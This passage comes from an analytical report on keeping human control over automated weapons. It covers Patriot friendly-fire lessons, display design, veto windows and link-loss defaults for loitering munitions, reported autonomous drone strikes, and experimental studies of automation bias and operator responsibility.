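The quickest response was the Air Force's ban on engaging without specific permission, which Hawley says took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot had been working well against missiles. It had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

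The Army later found a better substitute for standby, a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It prevents automatic engagements and requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It does what crews had wanted standby to do, without what Hawley calls the downside. With it, an order to ready the launchers should no longer be enough to fire one.

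It also reconsidered who should decide whether to fire. Hawley's 2007 report describes a Fire Coordination Center, modelled on the operations room of an Aegis cruiser, which would take over that decision from the isolated pair in the van. More people with a wider view of the traffic might have recognised the Tornado, but they would also need time to talk to each other. Hawley wrote that the Army still had to show that the centre could improve decisions quickly enough.

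The Army's attitudes also changed. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded its air defence centre, had asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system is sometimes wrong. Instructors began including incidents like those of 2003 in training and teaching crews how to query the system for evidence for or against a classification.

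But a trial of new Patriot software in about 2006 again produced mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft. It also had the same dropped tracks and lost connections that had led to the mistaken engagements in 2003. Hawley's team saw planners rewrite parts of the trial to suit poorly prepared crews, so the results may have understated how often such crews would fail in combat.

Faults in training were harder to correct than faults in equipment. When a trial exposed a hardware problem, the programme's managers had to submit a plan for fixing it, but the evaluators could only report training problems to the commands responsible. Hawley and the air defence school then built a demonstration course around repeated practice on difficult cases, with good results. Units were later able to buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered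 more important.

In 2017 Hawley found that the Army had not substantially lengthened Patriot training and still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in trials, especially when events did not follow the script. He complained that developers claimed to meet the official requirement for "positive human control" when they had provided little more than "a warm body" at the console. He considered an automated system with an inadequately trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

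### Army and Navy habits

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis to see how much an organisation influences its operators. The two systems offer similar levels of automation. Patriot's semi-automatic mode roughly corresponds to Auto SM on a warship, and its automatic mode to Auto-Special. The two services used the systems differently.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and training taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. On Aegis ships, several sailors take part in identifying a track, even when the software could do it alone. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might be faulty. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's approach was biased towards the machine and the Navy's towards human judgement. They add that neither approach prevents every accident, as the Vincennes case showed.

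This is a plausible explanation of why Patriot crews accepted wrong labels, but it doesn't show that the Navy's habits produce fewer mistakes. A cruiser has an operations room and Patriot had two people in a van, so the services differed in much more than attitude. The study also doesn't compare how often each system hit friendly forces per engagement.

The Navy manual also required less scepticism than it first appears to. Crews had to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get a correct IFF reply. Similar reasoning led the crew of the Gettysburg to fire on two Navy jets a month after the study came out, although the Navy was supposedly biased towards human judgement.

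### Decisions made years before the shot

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, traces the main cause back to how the Pentagon buys software. In the "waterfall" method, a contractor and the military first agree on requirements. The contractor then designs and builds the system, and operators try it only near the end. By then it is usually too late or too expensive to change the basic design.

Ding describes three ways this leads to accidents. Designers produce confusing controls because they haven't watched anyone use them. They miss hazards that an operator would have pointed out. And when late tests reveal a hazard, the programme goes ahead anyway. Hawley told Ding that an insect landing on one early Patriot interface could change the settings, and that the Army fielded the interface because it had already spent the money.

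There is good evidence for the last of these in Patriot's case. Prewar trials had shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 IFF had also performed poorly in exercises and was puzzled that nobody had robustly fixed it.

In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, argued that Aegis should display how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost, and operators had to compare successive altitudes themselves. Admiral Crowe's review recommended much the same feature, but only after the Vincennes shootdown. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting lasting a few hours.

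Ding offers this as an alternative to two older theories. One holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to recover. The other holds that experienced, safety-minded organisations can prevent them. Ding accepts that the ghost tracks fit the idea of an unforeseen interaction, but he doubts that better crews would have made much difference, because the poor IFF left crews too little time and information to overrule the system.

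That last claim goes too far for the Tornado. The Patriot crew had about a minute, according to the British account, and waiting would probably have changed the label. Software acquisition also cannot explain why a battery went to war without its communications equipment or its Mode 1 codes. Ding explains more persuasively why the label was so uninformative. Hawley agrees with much of this. He blames training too, but he criticises the same one-way development process, so the two explanations are less opposed than Ding's framing suggests.

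For contrast, Ding describes the Air Force software that scheduled flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Its developers worked closely with users and repaired an overload within 12 hours. This is a single success with a planning tool, and a bad schedule is easier to correct than a missile launch, but it shows that military developers can work with operators throughout a project. Before anyone writes the final code, a Patriot designer could do so cheaply by showing crews a mock-up screen and asking what they think the system will do next.

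### What the screen should show

Three rules for the display follow from these cases: it should show the current mode, what each order will trigger, and why the system classified a track as it did. Applied to the 2003 shootdowns, they would have meant something like this:

| What the operators had | What the display should add |
|---|---|
| Launchers on standby in automatic mode | "Will fire as soon as a launcher is ready" |
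| An order to ready the launchers | "This order will fire on track 12" |
| A symbol for an anti-radiation missile | The conditions that the track meets, and how close it is to failing one |
| No IFF reply | "Mode 4: no reply. Mode 1: not tried, codes missing" |
| A second battery reporting the same missile | Whether one fault could explain both reports |

The display should show what the system will do if the operator does nothing, because the word "automatic" doesn't make that clear to a tired operator. This information also has to appear wherever someone can give a relevant order. The director in the F/A-18 case was at battalion headquarters, so even a perfect display in the battery's van would not have been enough. A battery can be in automatic mode against ballistic missiles only, so the display should show the mode separately for each type of target.

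The system should warn operators about what an order will trigger only when the order would release a shot. If operators had to confirm every routine change to a launcher, they would soon confirm without reading the warning. A confirmation might take two or three seconds, which could matter against a ballistic missile. But a crew that has put its launchers on standby has already accepted some delay in return for a second look.

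The reasons behind a classification take up the most room on the screen, and an operator with ten seconds to decide can't read a paragraph. The system could show them only for the track it proposes to engage, with the weakest evidence at the top. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would then have seen first that their battery had never tried Mode 1. Crews also need to know how to use these reasons. The Cove draws this lesson for the new air defence system that Australia was about to introduce, whose operators would have to understand why it makes a recommendation and when to reject it.

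A designer can test the display by pausing a simulation without warning and asking the crew what the system will do if they do nothing, and what it will do if they give a particular order. In the earlier hypothetical comparison, switching between modes stopped being worthwhile once crews were wrong about the mode roughly one time in twenty. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below that, a designer would need 59 independent checks with no wrong answers. Some of those checks should come just after a change of shift, and others during a simulated attack.

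## Keeping a veto over a weapon already in the air: loitering munitions

A Patriot crew may have a minute or less to judge a track, but a loitering munition can circle for hours before it attacks. The extra time should make the munition easier to supervise, because an operator with doubts can look again, ask a colleague or send the drone round once more. But the operator needs a working radio link to look again or redirect the drone, and at some point in the final dive it can no longer turn away.

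### When the window opens and closes

The time a drone spends circling counts towards the veto window only after the operator knows of an intended attack. If the drone finds its own target and reports nothing, the operator has no veto window, even if the drone has been in the air all day.

Suppose a drone begins its dive 30 seconds before impact and cannot turn away in the last 4. The picture takes half a second to reach the operator, and a stop order takes another half second to reach the drone, which leaves a window of 25 seconds. The operator in the earlier invented example, with a median latency of 12 seconds and a spread of 0.5, would stop 93 per cent of such dives in time. If hills or buildings cut the link 10 seconds before impact, the window shrinks to 19 seconds and the share falls to 82 per cent.

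This assumes that the reason to stop is visible when the dive begins. If somebody walks up to the target 8 seconds before impact, the operator has only 3 seconds left to abort. An attentive operator with a median latency of 2 seconds would succeed about 79 per cent of the time, but no operator could succeed if the link had already been lost. A maker's promise that the operator can abort "before impact" is therefore incomplete unless the maker also says how many seconds before, measured over a poor link.

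### What the operator approves

Makers advertise most loitering munitions as having a human in the loop. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 of them and found that operators usually appear to authorise each strike, watch it through a two-way link and have the power to call it off. They relied on public material, much of it from manufacturers, and warn that this material can't show how much control operators really have.

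The Israeli Harpy is the main exception. Its maker, IAI, advertises an endurance of nine hours. In its autonomous mode, the operator chooses only an area and the kinds of radar signal to look for. If the radar it is attacking switches off, the Harpy can break off and resume circling. In this mode, the enemy's radar crew may be able to stop an attack more easily than the operator can. IAI later developed a data link for choosing targets remotely. It is unclear whether armed forces have used the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

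IAI's later Harop has a camera, so its operator can inspect an object before approving an attack on it. According to IAI, the operator can also abort the attack and try again with the same drone. An operator who aborts because of doubts therefore loses some time but not the weapon, and so has less reason to press on. But bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* describes the Harop as also able to work fully autonomously. If so, whether a human approves the attack depends on the mode.

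The War Zone describes a US Marine Corps trial of the Hero 400, another loitering munition, in which an operator started attacks on floating hulks and metal containers and aborted them before impact. The trial is good evidence that the abort function works, but weaker evidence that an operator would abort a mistaken attack in combat, because an operator who plans to abort doesn't have to notice that anything is wrong.

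The American Switchblade has a similar arrangement. A marketing executive at its maker, AeroVironment, said that the operator indicates what to look at and the onboard computer does the flying. Robotics Press' *Deployment Report* lists the larger Switchblade 600 as having a "wave-off" function for calling off an attack. But company officials have also said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". If so, future versions might need only a software change to remove the requirement for the operator's approval.

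Less is known about Russia's Lancet. Bode and Watts found references to AI in only two of the 24 systems they studied, the Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. A separate reconnaissance drone can reportedly send the Lancet-3 information about targets, which might give a human a second view but doesn't guarantee that anyone can call off the dive.

Many drones in Ukraine now steer themselves over the last stretch of flight, where jamming is often worst. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until recently both sides had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target after an operator had chosen it. The operator still approves a specific target, but the lock is meant to let the drone finish the attack without the operator, so the veto may end when the link is lost.

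| Weapon | What the human approves | Last chance to stop it | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, autonomous mode | An area and a type of radar | Launch, unless that version has a link | It carries on searching |
| Harop, with an operator | One object | During the dive | Unclear |
| Switchblade 600 | One object | Wave-off before impact | Unclear |
| Lancet | Probably one object | Unclear | Unclear |
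| Ukrainian drones with a final lock | One object | Loss of the link, or the point where the drone can't turn away | It carries on to that object |

Buyers of these weapons should insist on answers for every entry marked "unclear" in the table. Even a convincing demonstration of the abort button would not provide those answers, because the demonstration needs a working link.

### What the weapon should do when the link fails

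In missile defence, an operator's silence usually means that they are busy or undecided. With a loitering munition, it may mean that the enemy is jamming the link. The enemy can then choose when the default applies, so each option has to work even when the enemy is trying to exploit it.

| Default | What speaks for it under jamming | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | The drone attacks nothing that a human can no longer veto | A jammer can defeat every attack, and the drone has to come down somewhere |
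| Return | The crew may recover the drone | It needs reliable navigation, and it brings explosives back towards its own side |
| Keep waiting | The link may recover | The battery or fuel runs out, so the drone needs another default for that moment |
| Carry on with the last approved target | Jamming can't protect a target that a human has approved | Nobody can respond if civilians arrive or the target moves |

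The case for carrying on depends on how old the approval is. Suppose that in any minute there is a 2 per cent chance of something happening at the target that would make the operator call off the attack. If $q$ is the chance that this has happened since the operator last saw the target, aborting has the lower expected loss when

$$q\,C_F > (1-q)\,C_A,$$

where $C_F$ is the harm from a wrong strike and $C_A$ is the harm from losing a correct one. Ten seconds after the link fails, $q$ is about 0.3 per cent, and a wrong strike would have to be 300 times as bad as a lost attack to justify aborting. After ten minutes $q$ is 18 per cent, and 4.5 times as bad would be enough. After an hour it is 70 per cent, and aborting is better even if a wrong strike is only half as bad.

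The 2 per cent figure is invented, and it would be far lower for a radar in an empty desert than for a lorry near a market. Still, the calculation suggests that approvals should expire. A drone already in its dive could carry on for a few seconds, while one that had just received approval from far away would go back to waiting. When its battery ran low, it would come down at a place the crew had chosen beforehand.

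A stricter design would let the drone dive only while the operator holds down a button. Releasing the button or losing the link would abort the attack. This gives the operator the firmest control, but an enemy could stop every attack by jamming the link. AeroVironment's chief executive has promoted greater autonomy because it would make the company's weapons less vulnerable to electronic countermeasures. Armed forces that lose most of their drones to jamming will find that argument hard to reject.

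Whatever designers have the drone do when its link fails, the operator needs to see that setting beforehand. If the display reads "If the link fails now: dive on this vehicle", an operator with doubts would know to call off the attack immediately, while the order can still get through. The drone should also confirm that it has received any stop order.

### One operator and many drones

The Polish company WB Group claims that one operator can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions in a coordinated attack. The Turkish company STM (2025) released footage of six of its Kargu munitions attacking designated targets together. Bode and Watts warn that such groups could overload an operator, who may have only a brief look at each target.

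If ten drones dive together in the earlier example, the operator has 25 seconds to judge all of them. Working through them one at a time, the operator would finish the first in time in 93 per cent of cases, the second in about half and the third in about 7 per cent. On average, the operator would judge fewer than two of the ten in time. Starting the dives 25 seconds apart would allow more time for each drone, but the attack would then take more than four minutes, and the first explosion would warn people at the other targets.

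Because these weapons can wait, it would be better for the operator to approve the targets one by one while the drones circle. Any drone without an approval would keep circling. Waiting is much less dangerous here than when the target is an incoming missile. But at an average of 13.6 seconds per decision, the first approval would be about two minutes old by the time the operator gave the tenth. With the same 2 per cent risk per minute, there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one of the ten targets would have changed since it was approved. The operator therefore needs a final check of all ten targets, a way to call off each drone separately, and a single control that calls off the whole group.

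In the simulation by Mitchell and colleagues, operators with only four drones each still missed some orders to cancel an attack. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that would need a human only at the last step. If all 64 reached that step within two minutes, the human would have less than 2 seconds for each. That may be acceptable against a wave of attack drones with no friendly aircraft nearby, but the human would be approving the interceptions as a group.

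### Reported attacks without human approval

Drones may already have killed people without anyone approving the particular target. The evidence is weakest for Libya. A UN Panel of Experts wrote that, in fighting near Tripoli in March 2020, combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating forces. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity". Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage.

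The "or" leaves open which weapons hit whom, and a drone that can attack without a link may still have had one. The panel never stated outright that an autonomous drone had killed anybody. Howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the battle, which makes it harder to attribute deaths to any one weapon. Theatrum Belli, a French military site, points out that the panel gathered its evidence mostly from a distance, through witnesses and social media. It is hard to see how anyone could have known that the drones were flying without a link unless they had equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals.

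STM's chief executive denied the report, according to EurAsian Times, insisting that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the drone strikes. The Turkish official İsmail Demir also denied it, saying that Turkey's forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. But STM had earlier advertised the Kargu-2 in very different terms, as a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog notes (ICRC, 2023). Both men were describing how people are meant to use the drone, which doesn't settle what its users did in Libya. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher quoted in Rešlová's case, observed that a Kargu-2 attacking autonomously would look exactly like one under manual control.

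The account of the test near Bakhmut is more explicit, but it comes from one man, Kokhanovskyy. He told *New Scientist* in June 2026 that ten quadcopters had flown to the front two years earlier to find and attack targets by themselves. "There is no connection to the drone at all," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. People later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

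Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy makes drones and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on autonomous targeting in the final stage, so he has an interest in advertising a success. Nobody watched the attacks as they happened, and a later flight can find bodies without showing which weapon killed the soldiers or whether they had been trying to surrender. If his account is right, nobody could veto an attack after the drones were launched.

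Ukrainian officials maintained in October 2026 that people still decide whether to use lethal force, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom*. Yet Meduza reports that a former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has described Ukrainian tests in Crimea of systems that select their own targets. Officials may not count a test as normal use, but it would put people near the target in the same danger.

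A Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to Meduza, Ukrainian investigators found that drones of this type had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone used in this attack had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Experts could read the terrain images on its computer and said its code showed what kinds of target it had been trained to recognise. They believe an operator programmed it to fly to the petrol station, where the software would pick out something like a propane tank.

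The missing antennas are stronger evidence than the radio silence, because a silent drone might still be able to receive orders. But all these findings come from the Ukrainian side, and the reporters photographed the wreckage of two other drones, not the one that killed the civilians.

That drone apparently never reached its target. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that it hit a wall and exploded, scattering fragments. The deaths are therefore better evidence of the harm from a missing veto than of software choosing to attack people, since an operator with live video might have noticed the wall or the people sheltering nearby and turned the drone away. A veto would not have corrected the earlier human decision to attack a petrol station in a city.

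Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that once jamming cuts off a drone, only what its operators entered before launch remains relevant to their liability. Those entries are also the only control they still have over it. A designer who expects the link to fail therefore has to rely on preset limits on the area, flight time and types of target instead of a veto.

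### Requiring a human yes near protected sites

A 2026 proposal by Burak Oktenli would build such limits into the weapon. Writing in a personal capacity for the US Military Academy's Modern War Institute, Oktenli objects to systems that act by default while a human supervises. Oktenli argues that a system that finishes an action before the human can intervene has in practice acted without authority.

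Oktenli wants a mechanism outside the AI, preferably anchored in hardware, to decide whether the AI has permission to act. An enemy who fooled the AI with false inputs would still have to get past this mechanism. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a limited time and abort if no authorisation arrived. A loitering munition could reposition itself or collect more sensor data on its own, but it would need a human's explicit approval to strike near protected civilian infrastructure. The system would also hand the decision to a human if its inputs became less trustworthy or its proposed action did not match its own assessment.

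This suits loitering munitions better than missile defence, because a drone usually has time to pause. It also addresses a weakness of the carry-on default, since a drone that lost its link near a hospital would abort even if its software had identified the target with high confidence. But Oktenli argues for the design without reporting a trial, and the separate mechanism may share some of the AI's errors. If both rely on the same satellite navigation and an enemy falsifies the signal, both may place the drone over an empty field when it is over a town. An old map could also omit a school that is now a shelter.

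A designer could reduce that risk by making the protected zones larger and treating an uncertain position as inside one. Heavy jamming would then abort many legitimate attacks, and an enemy could exploit the rule by parking launchers beside a clinic. Commanders would be tempted to shrink the zones or switch the mechanism off, so the authority to do either should belong to someone other than the crew that wants to strike. The rule also requires a link through which a human can approve an attack. A drone built without an antenna, like those investigators described in Zaporizhzhia, could comply only by never attacking near a protected site.

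## Estimating and testing how often operators catch the machine's errors

Earlier examples used invented figures, assuming that an operator who acts in time judges 70 per cent of wrong engagements correctly, or that an operator with a veto saves half the friendly aircraft. Published experiments show what makes operators better or worse at noticing errors, but they can't replace those figures because they tested other people on other machines. To get real figures for a particular system, a designer has to present its crews with deliberate errors and count how many they stop.

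### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice pictures with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify the aircraft in each of ten more pictures, where some of these features were hidden. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could switch answers.

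Participants switched answers 23 per cent of the time. After adjusting for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people who knew least about AI switched in response to its advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people who knew a little more and 16 per cent for those who knew most. They interpret the peak as automation bias among people with a little knowledge. But switching is only a mistake if the advice is wrong. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than guessing, so it was reasonable to listen to an adviser said to have had "extensive testing and training".

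Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, examined wrong advice separately. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group.

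The number of rounds suggests that those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, but a designer needs to know what happens when it is wrong. In the study's regression, the estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer when the AI was wrong was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. These figures leave out people whose first answer was already wrong and who took the AI's agreement as confirmation, although an operator who makes the same mistake as the machine won't veto it either.

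The cadets' military education and training in AI may explain their lower rate, but there was no group of untrained cadets for comparison. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did and got 77 per cent right in practice, against the public's 52 per cent. The difference remained in a regression that adjusted for practice scores. In the same regression, people's stated trust in AI did not predict whether they followed its wrong advice, which is a good reason not to judge a crew by a questionnaire about trust.

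In both studies, participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas an air-defence operator normally sees the machine's label first. People are probably more willing to defend an answer they have already given, so operators may follow wrong labels more often than these participants did.

### Experiments closer to a command post

Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, asked 64 engineering students to choose which Tomahawk cruise missile in flight to redirect to a new target. The students worked from a printed table of missiles and targets. For one of two problems, the table also showed the computer's top three choices in order. Half the students had intelligence information that made the computer's first choice wrong.

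The students decided significantly faster with the ranking but were no more accurate overall. They made more mistakes when the ranking's first choice was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). Part of that difference may be because the problem was harder when the first choice was wrong, since students then had to reconcile the table with other information. Cummings and Guerlain nevertheless left recommendations out of their next prototype, which listed the available missiles and let the operator choose.

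In a simulated targeting task with 18 participants, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared aids that recommended a decision with an aid that only organised the information. When the aids were usually reliable, their occasional errors reduced accuracy more if the aid recommended a decision. This supports Cummings and Guerlain's choice, at least for systems that can't guarantee a correct recommendation.

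The drone simulation by Mitchell and colleagues is the closest of these experiments to a real veto, because the computer fired unless an operator intervened. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a later paper on the simulation, Cummings and Mitchell attribute the wrongful strikes in veto mode to automation bias and doubt that it is suitable for releasing weapons. Their data, from three people in each group, give only weak support for this. The people who fired manually also destroyed more wrong targets than the two groups with intermediate levels of help, and automation bias can't explain those strikes.

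These experiments put people under different kinds of time pressure:

| Experiment | Participants | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft |
| Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | The same |
| Cummings and Guerlain | 64 students | An observer timed decisions, with no stated limit |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 12 people, three of them in veto mode | Up to 30 seconds to veto, in veto mode |

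The two aircraft studies also included survey questions about AI, which participants answered without any such pressure. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify the aircraft. They then decided whether to overrule the adviser, which is the part that resembles a veto.

Time pressure may make people rely more heavily on wrong advice without making more of them follow it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports this result from an experiment in which people assessed pathology images with an AI's help, and their answers moved further towards the AI's errors when they were under time pressure. A pathologist can give a number between their own estimate and the machine's, but an operator must either stop the shot or allow it, so a small extra pull towards the machine would matter most when the operator was nearly undecided.

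People can also defer to a machine when the stakes look higher than in an aircraft quiz. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants separated enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. They reversed their own identifications when a robot disagreed, although it disagreed at random.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

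Improving a machine can make its remaining errors harder to notice. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the job by hand. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found more automation-bias errors when an aid was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

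One reason operators miss errors is that their attention lapses. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, people can't effectively watch for rare, unpredictable events for hours, and operators of systems that almost never fail tend to underestimate the chance of an error. An operator who has seen 5,000 correct labels has also had little practice at recognising a wrong one.

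Even a perfectly attentive operator would be likely to miss a larger share of the machine's errors when those errors are rarer. Suppose an odd detail, such as an unexpected climb, appears in 60 per cent of wrong proposals and 5 per cent of right ones. If the machine is wrong in 100 of 1,000 proposals, the operator will see the detail in 60 wrong proposals and 45 right ones, so the machine is wrong in 57 per cent of the cases where the detail appears. If the machine is wrong in only ten of 1,000 proposals, that figure falls to 11 per cent. An operator who considered stopping a right shot as bad as allowing a wrong one would stop the shot in the first case and allow it in the second.

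So some missed errors come from sensible reasoning with weak evidence. Telling operators to pay more attention won't prevent these errors, but giving them better evidence would, and so would making clear how bad each kind of mistake is. If hitting a friend is ten times as bad as letting a hostile through, the operator should stop any shot with more than about a 9 per cent chance of being wrong, including the one at 11 per cent.

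None of this makes reliability undesirable. Here are three invented machines, with an operator who catches a smaller share of errors as they become rarer:

| Wrong proposals per 1,000 | Share the operator stops | Wrong shots fired |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 40 | 40% | 24 |
| 10 | 20% | 8 |

Cutting the machine's errors from 100 to 40 makes the system as a whole slightly less safe, because the operator's performance falls faster than the machine's improves. The third machine is by far the safest, even though its operator catches only one error in five. But most of that safety comes from the machine, so it would be misleading to present the veto as the main safeguard. The gain could disappear if the improvement led commanders to use the machine in busier airspace.

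### Distrust of good advice

An operator who distrusts correct advice will stop correct engagements. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes research which found that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect automation to be perfect and react strongly to its mistakes. It also cites evidence that an aid less than about 70 to 75 per cent reliable can be worse than none, so distrust of a poor aid may be justified.

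Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of the easier rounds and the public did so in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that distrust was far more common than automation bias. Taken at face value, though, this would be an odd result.

If half the AI's advice was correct, the cadets received correct advice in about 258 of these rounds. The study reports that they rejected it 229 times. For all of these to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in nearly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice, yet they had scored 77 per cent in practice. The count probably includes many cases in which cadets had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed, so the study is better evidence about automation bias than about distrust.

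The Vincennes is a better example of people overlooking correct information from a machine. Its Aegis system showed the airliner climbing while a sailor reported that it was descending. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, however, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin overstate what it did when they write that it had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner.

### How much the operator's own information matters

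An operator can have the formal power to decide every shot and still have almost no influence on which shots the system fires. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure that influence. Let $Y$ be the machine's classification of a track and $Z$ what finally happens, which is either an engagement or none. The human share of causal responsibility is

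$$\text{Resp}(Z)=\frac{H(Z\mid Y)}{H(Z)},\qquad H(Z)=-\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z).$$

$H(Z)$ is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how uncertain it is before anyone knows the machine's classification. $H(Z\mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the classification is known. The human share is zero if the classification always determines the outcome, because no uncertainty remains, and 100 per cent if the outcome doesn't depend on the classification.

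Suppose the machine labels 500 of 1,000 tracks hostile and the other 500 friendly. An operator must approve every shot and may also order shots at tracks labelled friendly. If the operator overrules the machine equally often in both groups, the shares are:

| Tracks on which the operator overrules the machine, per 1,000 | Human share of responsibility |
|---|---|
| 500 | 100% |
| 100 | 47% |
| 10 | 8% |
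| 2 | 2% |
| 0 | 0% |

An operator who approves all but one of the 500 proposed shots, and adds one of their own, has a share of 2 per cent. This operator nominally made 1,000 decisions, but anyone who knew the machine's labels could have predicted 998 of them.

The measure captures how much influence the operator had, not whether that influence was good. An operator who corrected the machine's only two errors would score 2 per cent, as would one who overruled it twice for no reason. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent. A low score is therefore a warning that the human may be adding little, but a designer still has to find out whether the few interventions were right.

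Douer and Meyer also calculate the share that a fully rational operator would have. It depends largely on how well the human and the machine each distinguish targets from other objects. In their example, the human share falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as sensitive. The share rises again if the operator's weighting of mistakes differs greatly from the machine's, because an operator who cares much more about avoiding friendly fire has reason to depart from the machine's recommendation.

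The calculation assumes that the human and the machine use independent evidence. Operators who see only the track the software has built have no independent evidence, so they would catch a smaller share of the machine's errors than calculated. A camera, a flight plan or a radio call to the aircraft could raise that share. The model also ignores time, so it can give consent mode and veto mode the same score, even though in veto mode the weapon fires if the operator's stop arrives too late.

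Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model with people's behavior in two laboratory experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with participants' actual influence and with how responsible they felt. The exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a much better machine to help them, who relied on it less than they should have and so had more influence than the model recommended. Keeping a human involved can make decisions worse when the human knows less than the machine.

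### Planting errors in a realistic run

Evaluators testing the veto should plant errors that the crew doesn't know about. They can draw on the accidents described earlier, using errors such as a friendly aircraft with a failed IFF, a false missile track caused by radar interference, or two aircraft whose track numbers have been swapped. For each error, they should write down beforehand what the crew could see or ask that would reveal it. If there is nothing, the fault is in the display or the sensors, and training won't correct it.

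Test runs should use the real console, a full crew and ordinary traffic, with long quiet periods. They should take place in a simulator or on equipment that physically can't fire, because planting false tracks during a live watch could lead a crew to dismiss a real missile as part of the test.

For each planted error, the evaluators record whether the crew stopped the engagement while a stop could still work. A later stop counts as a miss. They should also record the reason for each miss, because an operator who never looked at the track needs a different remedy from one who looked and believed the label, or one who gave the right order too late.

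Latency is better reported as the share of all planted errors that the crew had stopped by 5, 10, 20 and 30 seconds after the alert. If a crew stops six errors in an average of 9 seconds and never notices the other four, the average is misleading because it leaves out those four. The share includes them, and a designer can compare it directly with the veto window.

The same test runs can be used to measure how often a crew vetoes correct engagements, and the share of errors it catches means little without this false-veto rate. Suppose one crew stops 60 per cent of wrong engagements and 2 per cent of correct ones, while another stops 80 per cent of wrong engagements and 20 per cent of correct ones. If 95 of 100 proposed targets are hostile, the first crew hits two friends and lets about two hostiles through. The second hits one friend and lets 19 hostiles through, but would rank higher on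 a test that counted only the errors caught.

### How many errors to plant

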